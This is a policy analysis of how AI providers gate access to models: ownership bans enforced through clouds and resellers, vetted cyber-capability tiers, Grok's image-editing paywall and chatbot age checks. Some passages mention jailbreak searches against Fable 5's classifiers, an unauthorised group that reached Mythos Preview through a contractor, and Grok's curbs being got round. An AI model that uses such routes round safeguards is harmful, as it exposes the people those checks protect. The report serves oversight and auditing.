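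### Why clouds and resellers are the hard case

Anthropic's written restrictions apply however a customer reaches the model. Anthropic (2024) had already limited customers on Google's cloud to the countries it supports. The ownership rule also covers cloud customers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also binds customers of authorised resellers. But Anthropic often lacks the information it needs to enforce the rule.

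| How the customer buys | Who usually holds the identity data | Who can usually close the account | Who earns the revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Through a cloud platform | Cloud company | Cloud company, sometimes at the developer's request | Both |
| Through a reseller | Reseller | Reseller, though the developer can cut off the reseller itself | Both |

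Contracts vary, so an auditor would have to read them. If Tanager buys Claude through a cloud platform, the cloud company may know its address, bank and owners. But it may also be able to sell Tanager storage and computing lawfully, and so have no reason of its own to care about Anthropic's 50% ownership threshold. Anthropic, meanwhile, may not know Tanager's name. Each company could then honestly deny knowing about a breach that their combined records would reveal. Binance had a similar gap because its brokers knew who their clients were and the exchange did not.

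A developer that lets the cloud company decide whether to cut off a customer may also be leaving the decision to the company with more to lose. Suppose Tanager spends $1 million a year on Claude and $4 million on the cloud company's other services. If losing Claude would make Tanager move everything to another cloud, the cloud company risks $5 million in annual sales by enforcing Anthropic's rule, while Anthropic risks only its share of the $1 million.

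The developer could correct much of this with a contract requiring the cloud company to ask each customer about ownership and pass on a yes or no, which would also keep the underlying documents in one place. Cloud companies may soon have to collect this information anyway. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US export rule published by the Bureau of Industry and Security in November, requires data centres to examine their customers' direct and indirect ownership as part of complying with new controls on advanced chips. A cloud company that has this information because of the chip rule would struggle to claim it is unavailable when a model developer asks for it.

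OpenAI requires intermediaries to seek its approval before giving customers direct access to a model. They do not need approval to use a model for their own app's features, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). This distinction may be hard to enforce, since an app that is little more than a chat box gives its users nearly the same thing as direct access.

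Approved services must maintain safeguards equivalent to OpenAI's, investigate suspected violations and coordinate enforcement so that a user banned from one service cannot simply move to another. Huxiu's commentary *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026) casts doubt on whether b.ai, a service owned by the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun, can comply in its present form. The service has more than two million users, who can log in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously. If OpenAI approves b.ai without changes to these login and payment methods, that will be evidence that its review is lax.

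Huxiu argues that OpenAI could easily eliminate unauthorised resellers but prefers to keep intermediaries because they reach customers it cannot easily serve, take on small and risky accounts, and can watch for distillation. These benefits are plausible, but it is implausible that OpenAI could easily eliminate resellers, because relays quickly replace closed accounts. An approval scheme can also be both genuine and profitable. Records of rejected applicants and later removals would show whether OpenAI turns down paying intermediaries that fail to meet its conditions.

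### Is lost revenue evidence of sincerity?

When Anthropic adopted its ownership rule, an executive told the *Financial Times* that it could reduce the company's global revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". The executive also accepted that rivals might win the business, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. A real loss of large customers is fairly good evidence that a provider is sincere, because the operator of a sham restriction tries to keep them. Binance, for example, pretended to exclude its best American customers because it wanted their fees.

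The executive's figure, however, was a forecast, and a company running a sham could publish the same number while leaving the accounts open. A list of the customers that fell under the rule in September 2025, showing what each spent before and after, would be better evidence.

Some of the lost revenue may also return through resellers. Suppose the excluded customers had been spending $300 million a year, and 70% of that spending comes back through resellers that keep a fifth of it. The provider still receives $168 million (300 × 0.7 × 0.8), so its net loss is $132 million. This can happen without the provider planning it. But if its sales through resellers in Singapore rose just as its direct sales to Chinese subsidiaries fell, it would have reason to check who the resellers' customers were.

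The size of a loss is hard to interpret without knowing the company's revenue. A loss of $200 million is 4% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion a year and 0.4% for one that takes in $50 billion. If a provider grows fast, a restriction that was expensive at first may soon cost it very little relative to its revenue. The excluded market may also grow, which makes exceptions more tempting.

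Anthropic may have had other reasons to accept the loss. In its announcement, it said that Chinese companies could use Claude to develop competing models through distillation, and it called for strong export controls. Outlook Business reports that Anthropic presented the loss as a way to draw attention to the risks and press for stronger public policy.

A company that wants to keep its technology from competitors has a selfish reason to make the restriction work, because every leak helps them. That makes a sham less likely, even if it is little evidence that the company cares about national security. A company that mainly wants influence in Washington could get much of that from the announcement alone, at least until someone exposed the leaks. Anthropic probably had both motives, and the forecast loss is not enough to distinguish them. Spending on detection after the publicity faded would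 be better evidence that it wanted the restriction to work.

### Privacy and nationality

Identity checks burden people who have done nothing wrong. According to Gadget Review, Persona's process creates templates of facial geometry, which count as biometric data. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that when the checks were announced, some users worried about what would happen to their data. A face is much harder to replace than a stolen password, so a provider has a legitimate reason to check only some of its users and to leave the images with a specialist.

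Privacy may justify a light identity check on individuals, but it is a poor excuse for never asking a large corporate customer who owns it. Some beneficial owners have good reasons for discretion, but businesses routinely disclose their owners to banks, and a provider could ask for the same information without scanning anyone's face.

The objection about nationality rests on complaints from Russian passport holders in autumn 2026. A Russian citizen on a four-year visa in New Zealand, a supported country, reported losing a paid account immediately after uploading a Russian passport, two days after Anthropic charged for the subscription. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia described similar problems, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026).

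Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) cautions that no independent evidence shows that nationality alone is the cause. One version of Anthropic's help page lists "account creation from an unsupported location" among the reasons for a ban, so someone who signed up in Moscow and then emigrated might lose their account even if they now live in a supported location. The user in Georgia published a message, apparently from Anthropic, saying that automated systems had found many signals of policy violations and that staff had reviewed them. It did not identify the violation, so the user had little to answer in an appeal.

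Results for Chinese passport holders varied over time as well as between users. One subscriber said that Anthropic had accepted a Chinese passport but later revoked access. EconoTimes reported that another passed a review on 31 October, faced a second one on 12 November, the day the updated policy took effect, and lost the account. These reversals could be arbitrary, but they could also occur if the document check established only identity and a separate review considered location or resale. People who lose an account are more likely to post about it than people who keep one, so the posts cannot show how common either outcome was.

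Anthropic's privacy promises are another way to test the nationality explanation. Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm who people are and to meet its legal and safety obligations. If its software closed accounts whenever the document came from Russia, Anthropic would need to explain which of those purposes this served. In June 2026 it could have pointed to the US order against access by foreign nationals. After that order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality. But the government had lifted the order months before the autumn complaints.

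A passport is poor evidence of where someone lives. Meduza reports that the bans affected Russians abroad who had no residence permit elsewhere, which might mean that Anthropic treated the passport as proof of location when it had no better evidence. OpenAI accepts residence permits and work authorisation cards as identification, but it requires any document to come from a country it supports. A Russian in New Zealand with only a Russian passport might therefore fail OpenAI's check too. However, the rule is public, a local driving licence could solve the problem, and a failed check does not take away existing access.

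## Usage tiers: when limited access reduces risk and when it only sets a price

A provider can limit what a customer gets even after checking the customer's identity. AI companies call many of these limits tiers and describe some as safety measures. To judge whether a tier is a safety measure, an auditor has to look at the condition for entering it. If dangerous users can meet that condition as easily as anyone else, it will not keep them out.

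### Three things called tiers

| Kind of tier | Condition | What the condition measures | Harm it can reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume limit that rises with spending | Payment history and good standing | How long and how reliably a customer has paid | Fraud, and abuse that needs a great many requests |
| Feature sold to subscribers | A paid plan | Willingness to pay | Little, apart from making throwaway accounts more expensive |
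| Risky capability for vetted users | Approval after a review | Who the customer is, what work they do and how well they protect their accounts | Misuse of that capability |

Volume limits help against spam or distillation, but they do little against someone who needs a single working cyberattack. Even under the $500 monthly cap on Anthropic's Start tier, a customer could buy up to 10 million output tokens, or several million words, at Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million.

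Charging for a feature has even less to do with harm, though a provider may have good reasons for it. A price tier becomes a sham restriction only if the provider presents it as protection. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, for example, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for two weeks and then charge extra until it had enough computing capacity, and it described this as a price tier.

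### From invited partners to Mythos and Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at exploiting software flaws, from the public and began offering vetted access by invitation under the name Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) listed Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft among the partners, along with roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June Anthropic expanded the project from about 50 partners to about 200, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The first partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws, which is good evidence that they used the model for its intended purpose, though it doesn't rule out misuse by one of them.

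Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools while also selling those tools. Anthropic could have chosen Amazon, Google and Microsoft because they are business partners that offer Claude on their clouds, or because they run software on which much of the world depends, so their inclusion doesn't show whether it favoured its partners. Records of how Anthropic chose the less famous organisations would be more informative.

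On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but classifiers sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and suspected distillation attempts, to a weaker model, and users were notified when this happened. Glasswing partners could use Claude Mythos 5, which lacked the hacking safeguards. Both cost the same per token, so a customer could not get the hacking capability by paying more.

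The barrier between the two models was real but imperfect. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, though the testers did not try to evade them. Outside testers then spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test, and Amazon's researchers later found a narrower way around the safeguards.

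Fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered the classifiers. Anthropic did not say how many of those sessions included harmful requests, so the figure doesn't measure misuse or false blocks.

### Inside a vetted-access scheme

Organisations can now apply for this kind of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels since October 2026:

| Level | Work it covers | Who may apply | Main evidence | Maximum users |
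|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Identity check, description of the work, basic account security | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Attacking systems with their owners' permission, writing attack code | Organisations | Proof of an established security team or testing business, stricter account security, background checks | 75 |
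| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | Proof of authority to test such systems, and a review in collaboration with the US government | 25 |

The screening gets stricter as the work gets more dangerous. Defense Access depends largely on who the applicants are and what they say they do, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. For Red Team Access, a testing firm might submit an accreditation in its own name, and Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a public registry. It usually considers a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot too weak. But at every level, organisations attest to their own security controls, so a careless or dishonest applicant could overstate them.

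A refused applicant can try again after seven days, so with a two-day review, an impostor could apply about 40 times a year. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of fooling the reviewers, the impostor would have an 87% chance of getting in within a year (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Reviewers could make this much less likely by comparing each application with earlier ones, so an auditor should check whether they do.

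OpenAI's Daybreak also ties approval to capability. Customers with Blue approval get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but only those with Red approval get fewer refusals on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The GPT-6 Cyber model requires a further approval. Individuals must log in with a hardware security key, a small device that makes approved accounts harder to steal. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to start using one or lose access.

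Both companies limit ordinary approvals to internal security work and prohibit customers from passing the access on. Anthropic requires a security firm to get separate approval for each service it offers clients. It accepts services in which the firm's own staff run the model, and some defensive products that don't let customers prompt it. It does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that someone who receives only a suggested repair cannot ask for an attack instead.

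Anthropic monitors the programme by retaining customers' data, normally for 30 days on Mythos models, and by having people review automated safety flags. It may narrow or withdraw access when it sees a breach of its policies, and it lists serving customers without approval as grounds for removal. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit of Red Team users, all its workspaces automatically lose access until it is back within the limit.

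The companies publish more about admissions than about refusals or misuse. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in September. Neither company's programme documents give the number of applicants refused, customers removed or cases of misuse found. Without the number of applicants, readers can't tell whether 2,000 approvals reflect strict or lax screening. Even a high approval rate might only mean that most applicants were honest.

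Users can also lose access through technical faults. In August, a user complained on OpenAI's forum that approved access had disappeared overnight, in a thread titled *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026). An auditor counting removals for misuse would have to exclude such faults.

The best-known reported leak bypassed customer screening. According to Fortune (2026), Bloomberg reported in April that an unauthorised group had been using Mythos Preview since its release, having gained access partly through a member who was a contractor for Anthropic. The group had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. Such a leak is weak evidence of how well Anthropic vets customers, but it raises the question of how carefully the company controls contractors' access.

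### Grok's image editing

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used it to alter photographs of real people, including children, so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

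Around 9 January, Grok's account announced that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. TechSpot noted that anyone could still do so in the separate Grok app. It later reported that even on X, the paywall blocked free users only from making requests in public replies to Grok, and that they could still edit images on X's desktop site and in its mobile app. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they called the change "insulting" and "not effective".

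In mid-January X's safety team announced broader measures, according to DW. The team said it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers, and that X would block the generation of such images where they are illegal. Image creation and editing would remain limited to subscribers. Musk asked on X whether anyone could break Grok's image moderation, which could have been a request for testing or a boast.

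X based the block on the law in the user's location, but the harm falls on the person in the photograph. A user in a country that allows such images could still alter a picture of someone in Britain, where X applied the block. The block may therefore limit X's legal exposure more than it limits the harm.

On 15 January, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still edit images with Grok. A company may need more than a day to introduce a change everywhere, so this test alone is weak evidence of bad faith. The later results are harder to excuse. Nine reporters tested the new limits for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts (82%), according to Malwarebytes. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated.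 Five days later, it produced such images for 29 of 43 prompts (67%).

That fall could be due to chance, because the reporters used so few prompts. But systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts, so a stricter control was possible. The reporters tested what Grok would produce rather than who could use it, so their results are better evidence about the ban on certain images than about the paywall.

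In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated images were still on the Grok platform. The images may predate the new limits, so they are better evidence of poor removal than of continued generation.

The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later Ofcom (2026) called X's measures "a welcome development" but kept the case open. The European Commission began its own investigation on 26 January, and the UK's data protection regulator followed on 3 February.

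Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok app, because the Online Safety Act generally covers such images only if users can share them with each other or if the chatbot searches the internet. The January paywall had thus left open an app that Ofcom largely had no power to regulate. This may be a coincidence, but the gap in the law gave xAI less legal reason to restrict the app.

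As of 14 October, Ofcom was still investigating whether X had met its duties on illegal content and had made no findings on that question, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had separately found that accounts without age verification could see age-gated pornography under certain conditions, a problem not directly related to the Grok reports. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom set that part of the case aside without deciding whether X had broken the law.

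The Commission's investigation was also unfinished in early December. Vergnolle argues that X should have covered Grok in the annual risk reports that EU law requires, but none of the three it produced mentioned Grok. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and concludes that xAI removed safeguards or never built them for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. A team that small would be strong evidence of neglect, but the claim about motive goes beyond neglect, and neither Ofcom nor the Commission has yet ruled on it.

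### Telling a risk tier from a price tier

To decide whether a tier reduces risk or only sets a price, an auditor can ask whether its condition is linked to the risk, whether users can get the same capability another way, whether large customers avoid the condition, and whether the provider ever removes anyone. Anthropic's Red Team Access does well on most of these questions, while Grok's paywall of 9 January does badly.

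An auditor can test whether a tier's requirements reduce risk by asking whether the user the provider most wants to exclude could meet them. A criminal hacker would have trouble producing a testing firm's accreditation or a year-old business with certified staff. But someone who wanted to use Grok to undress a colleague in a photograph needed only a subscription. Where the paywall did work, it also blocked free users with harmless requests, such as brightening a holiday picture, while admitting abusers who paid.

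An auditor who examines only the product named in an announcement can easily miss other routes. Anthropic requires programme approval on its own API and on the cloud platforms that offer this access, and its partners' products are supposed to return only finished results. The reported contractor leak is an exception, but Anthropic did not offer that route to the public. Free users of Grok could go to X's desktop site, X's mobile app or the separate Grok app, all controlled by xAI or X.

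Attackers can also get the same capability from rival models, which a provider cannot prevent. Anthropic describes Glasswing as giving defenders time before attackers obtain similar capabilities. Once a freely available model can do the same work, the tier no longer keeps that capability from attackers, and a provider that still charges for admission should explain what risk remains.

The auditor should check whether large customers get exemptions like those Binance gave its VIPs. Anthropic lets some customers keep an existing exemption from data retention, even on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest restricted model. These customers must still pass the vetting, but Anthropic has less data to detect misuse later. On Amazon's Bedrock cloud, the programme is for now open only to exempt customers, because Bedrock does not support the human review that other customers must accept.

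A bank or hospital may have good reasons to keep its data private, and Anthropic is developing a system that would run automated monitoring on data the customer stores. The exemption would look worse if Anthropic granted it according to spending. An auditor could check for this by comparing the customers Anthropic exempted with those it refused. Grok's paywall required no exemption, because payment was the condition for access. X's later ban on editing real people into revealing clothing was better in this respect, since it applied to subscribers too.

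Anthropic has written rules for removing customers but hasn't published how many it has removed. A new programme that screens customers carefully might legitimately have removed nobody. But if its monitoring had flagged serious misuse and every customer had kept access, Anthropic would barely be enforcing its rules. The auditor would need to see the flags and what staff did about them, and would need the same records from X to find out whether it had banned any subscribers.

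### Does payment deter misuse?

Defenders of a paywall can reply that payment helps identify users. Subscribers have given X a name and card details, so the police may be able to find them, and X can make it more expensive for them to return after a ban. DW reported that xAI limited image editing to subscribers to stop anonymous users from abusing it. The argument has some force because banks usually check cardholders' identities.

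A trail deters people only if they expect someone to follow it and punish them. In Britain, sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent was already illegal in early January, but Ofcom notes that creating or requesting one became unlawful only on 6 February. During the paywall's first month, police could have followed the trail to a subscriber who had made such an image but committed no offence under those rules because they had kept it private. Such images of children were illegal throughout.

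X has also faced a dispute over what its paid subscriptions prove. In late 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million, partly over the blue checkmarks it sells with subscriptions. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that regulators said the checkmarks involved deceptive design and could expose users to scams. X is asking a court to annul the decision, with the US government's support.

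Payment can be one part of a risk tier. Anthropic's programme is not available on its free plan, and OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a security key. But both companies also ask who the applicant is and what work they do.

A paywall may also reduce harm just because few people pay. Suppose 5% of Grok's users subscribe, and subscribers abuse it as often as everyone else. A paywall with no loopholes would then cut abuse by 95% without deterring anyone, just as admitting a random 5% of users would. X could check whether payment also deters abuse by comparing subscribers with free users in December 2025, before the paywall, when only subscribers had given payment details that could identify them. If both groups requested sexualised images of real people about as often, being identifiable was probably deterring very few subscribers.

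## Age gates on chatbots: what they check and how often they are wrong

Requiring payment was a poor way to restrict Grok's image editing because payment had little to do with the harm. Age is a better condition for keeping children out of sexual or violent conversations, but a chatbot provider has to infer it from a typed birth date, the user's behaviour, a face or a document. Each of these can be wrong in a different way.

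### A typed birth date

The cheapest gate asks for a date of birth and calculates the user's age from it. It rarely turns away adults, who have no reason to claim to be younger, but it stops only the children who answer truthfully. A false answer also keeps the age in the company's records wrong as the child gets older. *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, gives the example of a 12-year-old who claims to be 14 and is recorded as 16 two years later.

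A birth-date box works better if the company remembers the first answer. Someone who enters a date that makes them 13, gets refused and comes back with an earlier date is probably 13. Australia has banned under-16s from holding accounts on large social media platforms since 10 December 2025. Its online safety regulator, eSafety, found that some platforms blocked a second attempt for only a few hours, so a child who was refused could get in the next day.

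### Age predicted from behaviour

Age-prediction software estimates a user's age or age group from records of how they use their account. ChatGPT's version also uses the age the user has stated, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*. Most users don't have to do anything extra. But the software may mistake a teacher who spends every evening on homework questions for a pupil, or a 16-year-old who writes code at night for an adult.

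Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) describes a test of this method on social media. The regulator asked four services how many users received child protections, then compared the answers with its own estimates of how many children used each service. Some services' figures were consistently lower than Ofcom's, which suggests that they had missed a large share of the children. Part of the gap may exist because Ofcom's estimates included people who had not logged in, while the services mostly counted accounts.

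Ofcom named none of the four services and did not publish the size of the gaps, so the test does not show what share of children the age checks missed. It also compares only totals, so a service that missed 10,000 children and mistook 10,000 adults for children would still match Ofcom's estimate.

Age prediction also takes time, because a child has to use the service before the software has anything to judge. eSafety found that some platforms' models appeared to take months to flag an account with high confidence. Ofcom doubts that current systems could enforce a ban at the point of entry, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026). A provider can treat every new user as a minor in the meantime, but that also restricts adults.

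### Age estimated from a face

Face estimation takes a selfie and returns an age, or only whether the person is over an age limit. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, tested six programs on millions of photographs from government files. On visa photographs, the most accurate program was wrong by about three years on average. An error of that size hardly matters for a 40-year-old, but it could let a 16-year-old pass as 18. Selfies taken in dim light may also give worse results than posed visa photographs.

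The usual remedy is a challenge age, a pass mark above the legal limit. If an adult service admits only people who look at least 25, a 17-year-old has to look at least eight years older than they are to get in. Many people aged 18 to 24 then have to prove their age some other way. Ofcom found that four of the five social media services that put adult content behind an age check used face estimation without a challenge age.

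A service should also check that a live person is in front of the camera, since a child might otherwise use a picture of an adult. Two of the four dating services that Ofcom examined had no such check in late 2025, though the services have since begun to improve their age gates.

Retries weaken a face check further. Good practice is to allow no more than five attempts, but eSafety found platforms that allowed ten or more. If a check wrongly passed a 15-year-old 20% of the time and each attempt were independent, the child would have a 67% chance of passing within five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵) and a 93% chance within 12. The real increase would be smaller because the same face tends to get similar estimates, but a cap costs the platform almost nothing.

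### Documents, and figures that look like error rates

Document checks that verify a customer's identity also supply a date of birth. If the document is genuine and belongs to the user, the age is exact, so a 17-year-old is no harder to detect than a 12-year-old. Minors can still get through with forged or borrowed documents, or by having an adult complete the check for them. The checks also wrongly block adults who have no accepted document or do not want to show one to a chatbot company.

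Companies publish little about how often document checks fail, and some figures that look like error rates aren't. Across the services Ofcom analysed, an average of 57.8% of people who completed an age check passed as adults. The other 42% could include, in unknown proportions, children the checks correctly stopped, adults they wrongly refused and adults below a challenge age.

The dating services reported an even more misleading number. They later identified fewer than 0.04% of users who completed an age check as under 18, but this counts only the minors they caught. In December 2025, 12% of UK internet users aged 15 to 17 visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps, the same share as in May, before the new child-safety duties took effect. Visitors in that age group spent an average of one to four hours on each app that month, so some of them had probably got in. Most users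 of three of the four services saw only a face check, so these results are better evidence about face checks than about document checks.

### What moving the threshold does

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 10% are minors. Its software catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The software therefore misses 10,000 minors and flags 45,000 adults, so a third of the people it flags are adults. The table compares this setting with a more lenient one and a stricter one.

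| Setting | Minors caught | Minors passed | Adults flagged | Adults as a share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 70% of minors, flags 1% of adults | 70,000 | 30,000 | 9,000 | 11% |
| Catches 90% of minors, flags 5% of adults | 90,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| Catches 98% of minors, flags 20% of adults | 98,000 | 2,000 | 180,000 | 65% |

Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one catches 20,000 more minors and flags 36,000 more adults, or 1.8 for each extra minor. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one catches only 8,000 more minors and flags another 135,000 adults, or about 17 for each extra minor. A provider that stops at the middle setting has decided, perhaps without saying so, that protecting one more minor is worth inconveniencing about two adults but not 17.

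Whether that is reasonable depends on what happens to the people it flags. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager keeps the account and can ask for a correction. If the provider closed flagged accounts instead, the same 5% would be much harder to justify. It also depends on the risk to minors, since letting 10,000 of them into a version with slightly coarser jokes is less serious than letting them into sexual roleplay.

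The proportion of flags that are wrong also depends on how many users are minors. If only 2% of the million users were minors, the middle setting would catch 18,000 of them and flag 49,000 adults, so 73% of those flagged would be adults. A provider using the same software could then truthfully complain that most of its flags were wrong.

A face check that lets misjudged adults correct the error can also let minors through. Suppose all 90,000 minors caught at the middle setting try it, and it wrongly passes 10% of them. Another 9,000 minors would get the adult version, raising the leak rate from 10% to 19%. Something similar may have happened in Australia, where at least one platform invited users who had declared they were under 16 to take an age check in case they had entered the wrong date. eSafety considered it obvious that many children would try it.

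### The UK's "highly effective" test

Britain's Online Safety Act requires some services to use age checks that are "highly effective" at determining whether a user is under 18. Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024), last updated in June 2025, sets four criteria:

- Technical accuracy: the method gets ages right in laboratory tests.
- Robustness: it also gets them right in real use, and the service has dealt with workarounds that children can easily find.
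- Reliability: it gives reproducible results, based on trustworthy evidence.
- Fairness: it avoids or minimises bias against particular groups.

Ofcom does not limit the share of children an age check may let through. It lists seven methods that can meet its criteria if a service runs them well, including face estimation, photo identification, credit cards and checks through a bank or mobile network. It rules out self-declaration, however a service words the question. It also rejects debit cards, which people can hold before they are 18, and terms of use that merely forbid children to use the service.

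Neither list includes behaviour-based prediction. Ofcom now says that services using it should replace or supplement it unless they can produce reliable evidence that it is highly effective. The UK's data protection regulator accepts prediction as a way to find under-13s who have got past a robust gate, but not as a substitute for a weak or missing one.

Ofcom's guidance on VPNs is limited to telling services not to host or permit material that encourages children to get around their checks, such as links to a VPN. In Ofcom's surveys, a quarter of children aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN in the previous six months, though not necessarily to avoid an age check, and 5% of children said they had bypassed an age gate, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*. Children may be reluctant to admit it, so 5% is probably too low.

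These duties mainly concern pornography and other specified harmful material. The Act doesn't require a service to set a minimum age, or to use highly effective checks if it sets one. A chatbot's checks on its own age limit could therefore fall well short of Ofcom's criteria without breaking this part of the law.

### Australia's "reasonable steps" test

The Australian ban requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts. The regulator, eSafety, judges all of a platform's steps together, taking account of its circumstances. To prove a breach, eSafety has to show that the platform lacked appropriate systems and processes, not just that some children still have accounts. A court can then impose a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

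Platforms can't rely on self-declaration alone, but eSafety prescribes no particular method or minimum accuracy, according to AEI's *Identifying Under-16s for Social Media Management*. eSafety recommends a succession of checks, with a stronger one whenever the platform has reason to doubt an earlier result. AdNews' *Social media given a 'how to' on keeping children out* reports that eSafety may consider it unreasonable to check everyone if existing data can reliably indicate age, and that a platform can't make government identification the only option.

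Australia expects more of platforms on VPNs than Britain does. Its regulator, eSafety, wants age checks to be reasonably resistant to circumvention, and its public guidance says platforms should try to stop children from using VPNs to appear to be abroad.

The early results show why the test looks at systems. Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, but eSafety warned against treating that number as evidence of compliance because one child may have several accounts. In a survey of 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15, the share whose child had an account fell from 49.7% before the ban to 31.3% after it. Two-thirds of the parents who explained why their child still had an account said the platform had not yet asked the child to verify their age. Parents don't see everything their children do, but if they are right, most of these children kept their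 accounts without having to evade an age check.

That ban does not target chatbots. Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026) reports that Australia's parliament passed a separate law in November 2026 creating a digital duty of care. The lower house had backed an amendment requiring online services to protect children from chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence. The amendment does not prohibit children from using chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*.

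### ChatGPT and Character.AI

Panzer (2026) reported in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* that OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026, with the EU to follow. Users who give an age under 18 at sign-up get the teen version automatically, and age prediction is meant to find minors who did not. The software can reclassify an account later, but it stops once the user has verified their age. This respects the privacy of adults who have already shown a document, but it also means the software will not detect when a verified adult hands the account to a child.

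OpenAI's guide to the system says age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate. Reports of adults stuck in teen mode show that false blocks occur, but not how common they are or how many teenagers the system misses. Outsiders would find both hard to measure. They can test a birth-date box in a minute, but testing prediction may require running realistic accounts for weeks.

Two business decisions make the missing numbers more important. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*, OpenAI linked age checks to a plan to allow adults some previously restricted content, so a teenager mistaken for an adult may now see more. OpenAI also shows no advertisements in accounts that it predicts belong to minors, which is a sensible protection but gives the company a financial reason to classify doubtful users as adults. An auditor should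 find out whether the staff responsible for advertising revenue can influence the threshold.

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented or famous characters, went further than OpenAI. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended chats, but left them some other features. More than 2.1 million of its roughly 21 million US accounts are registered to minors, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026). That count excludes minors who registered as adults. The company could identify the registered minors from its own records, without prediction software, so an auditor should check their accounts first.

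In October 2026, forty state attorneys general said Character.AI's limits were voluntary and incomplete, and that children could get around them or a new owner could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The company had already filed for bankruptcy by then and has since chosen a buyer. Its chief executive said the new owner was committed to upholding safety standards (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). A commitment in a sale announcement is weak evidence, but readers will be able to compare it easily with the buyer's first changes to the age gate.

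### Enforcement against AI services

Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders in January 2026, alleging that the company marketed the service as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual content and self-harm material, and that it collected children's data without parental consent. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) found no court ruling on these allegations. The state also points to characters modelled on *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*. Users create many of Character.AI's characters, so the existence of these ones is weaker evidence of the company's intentions than promoting them to new users would be.

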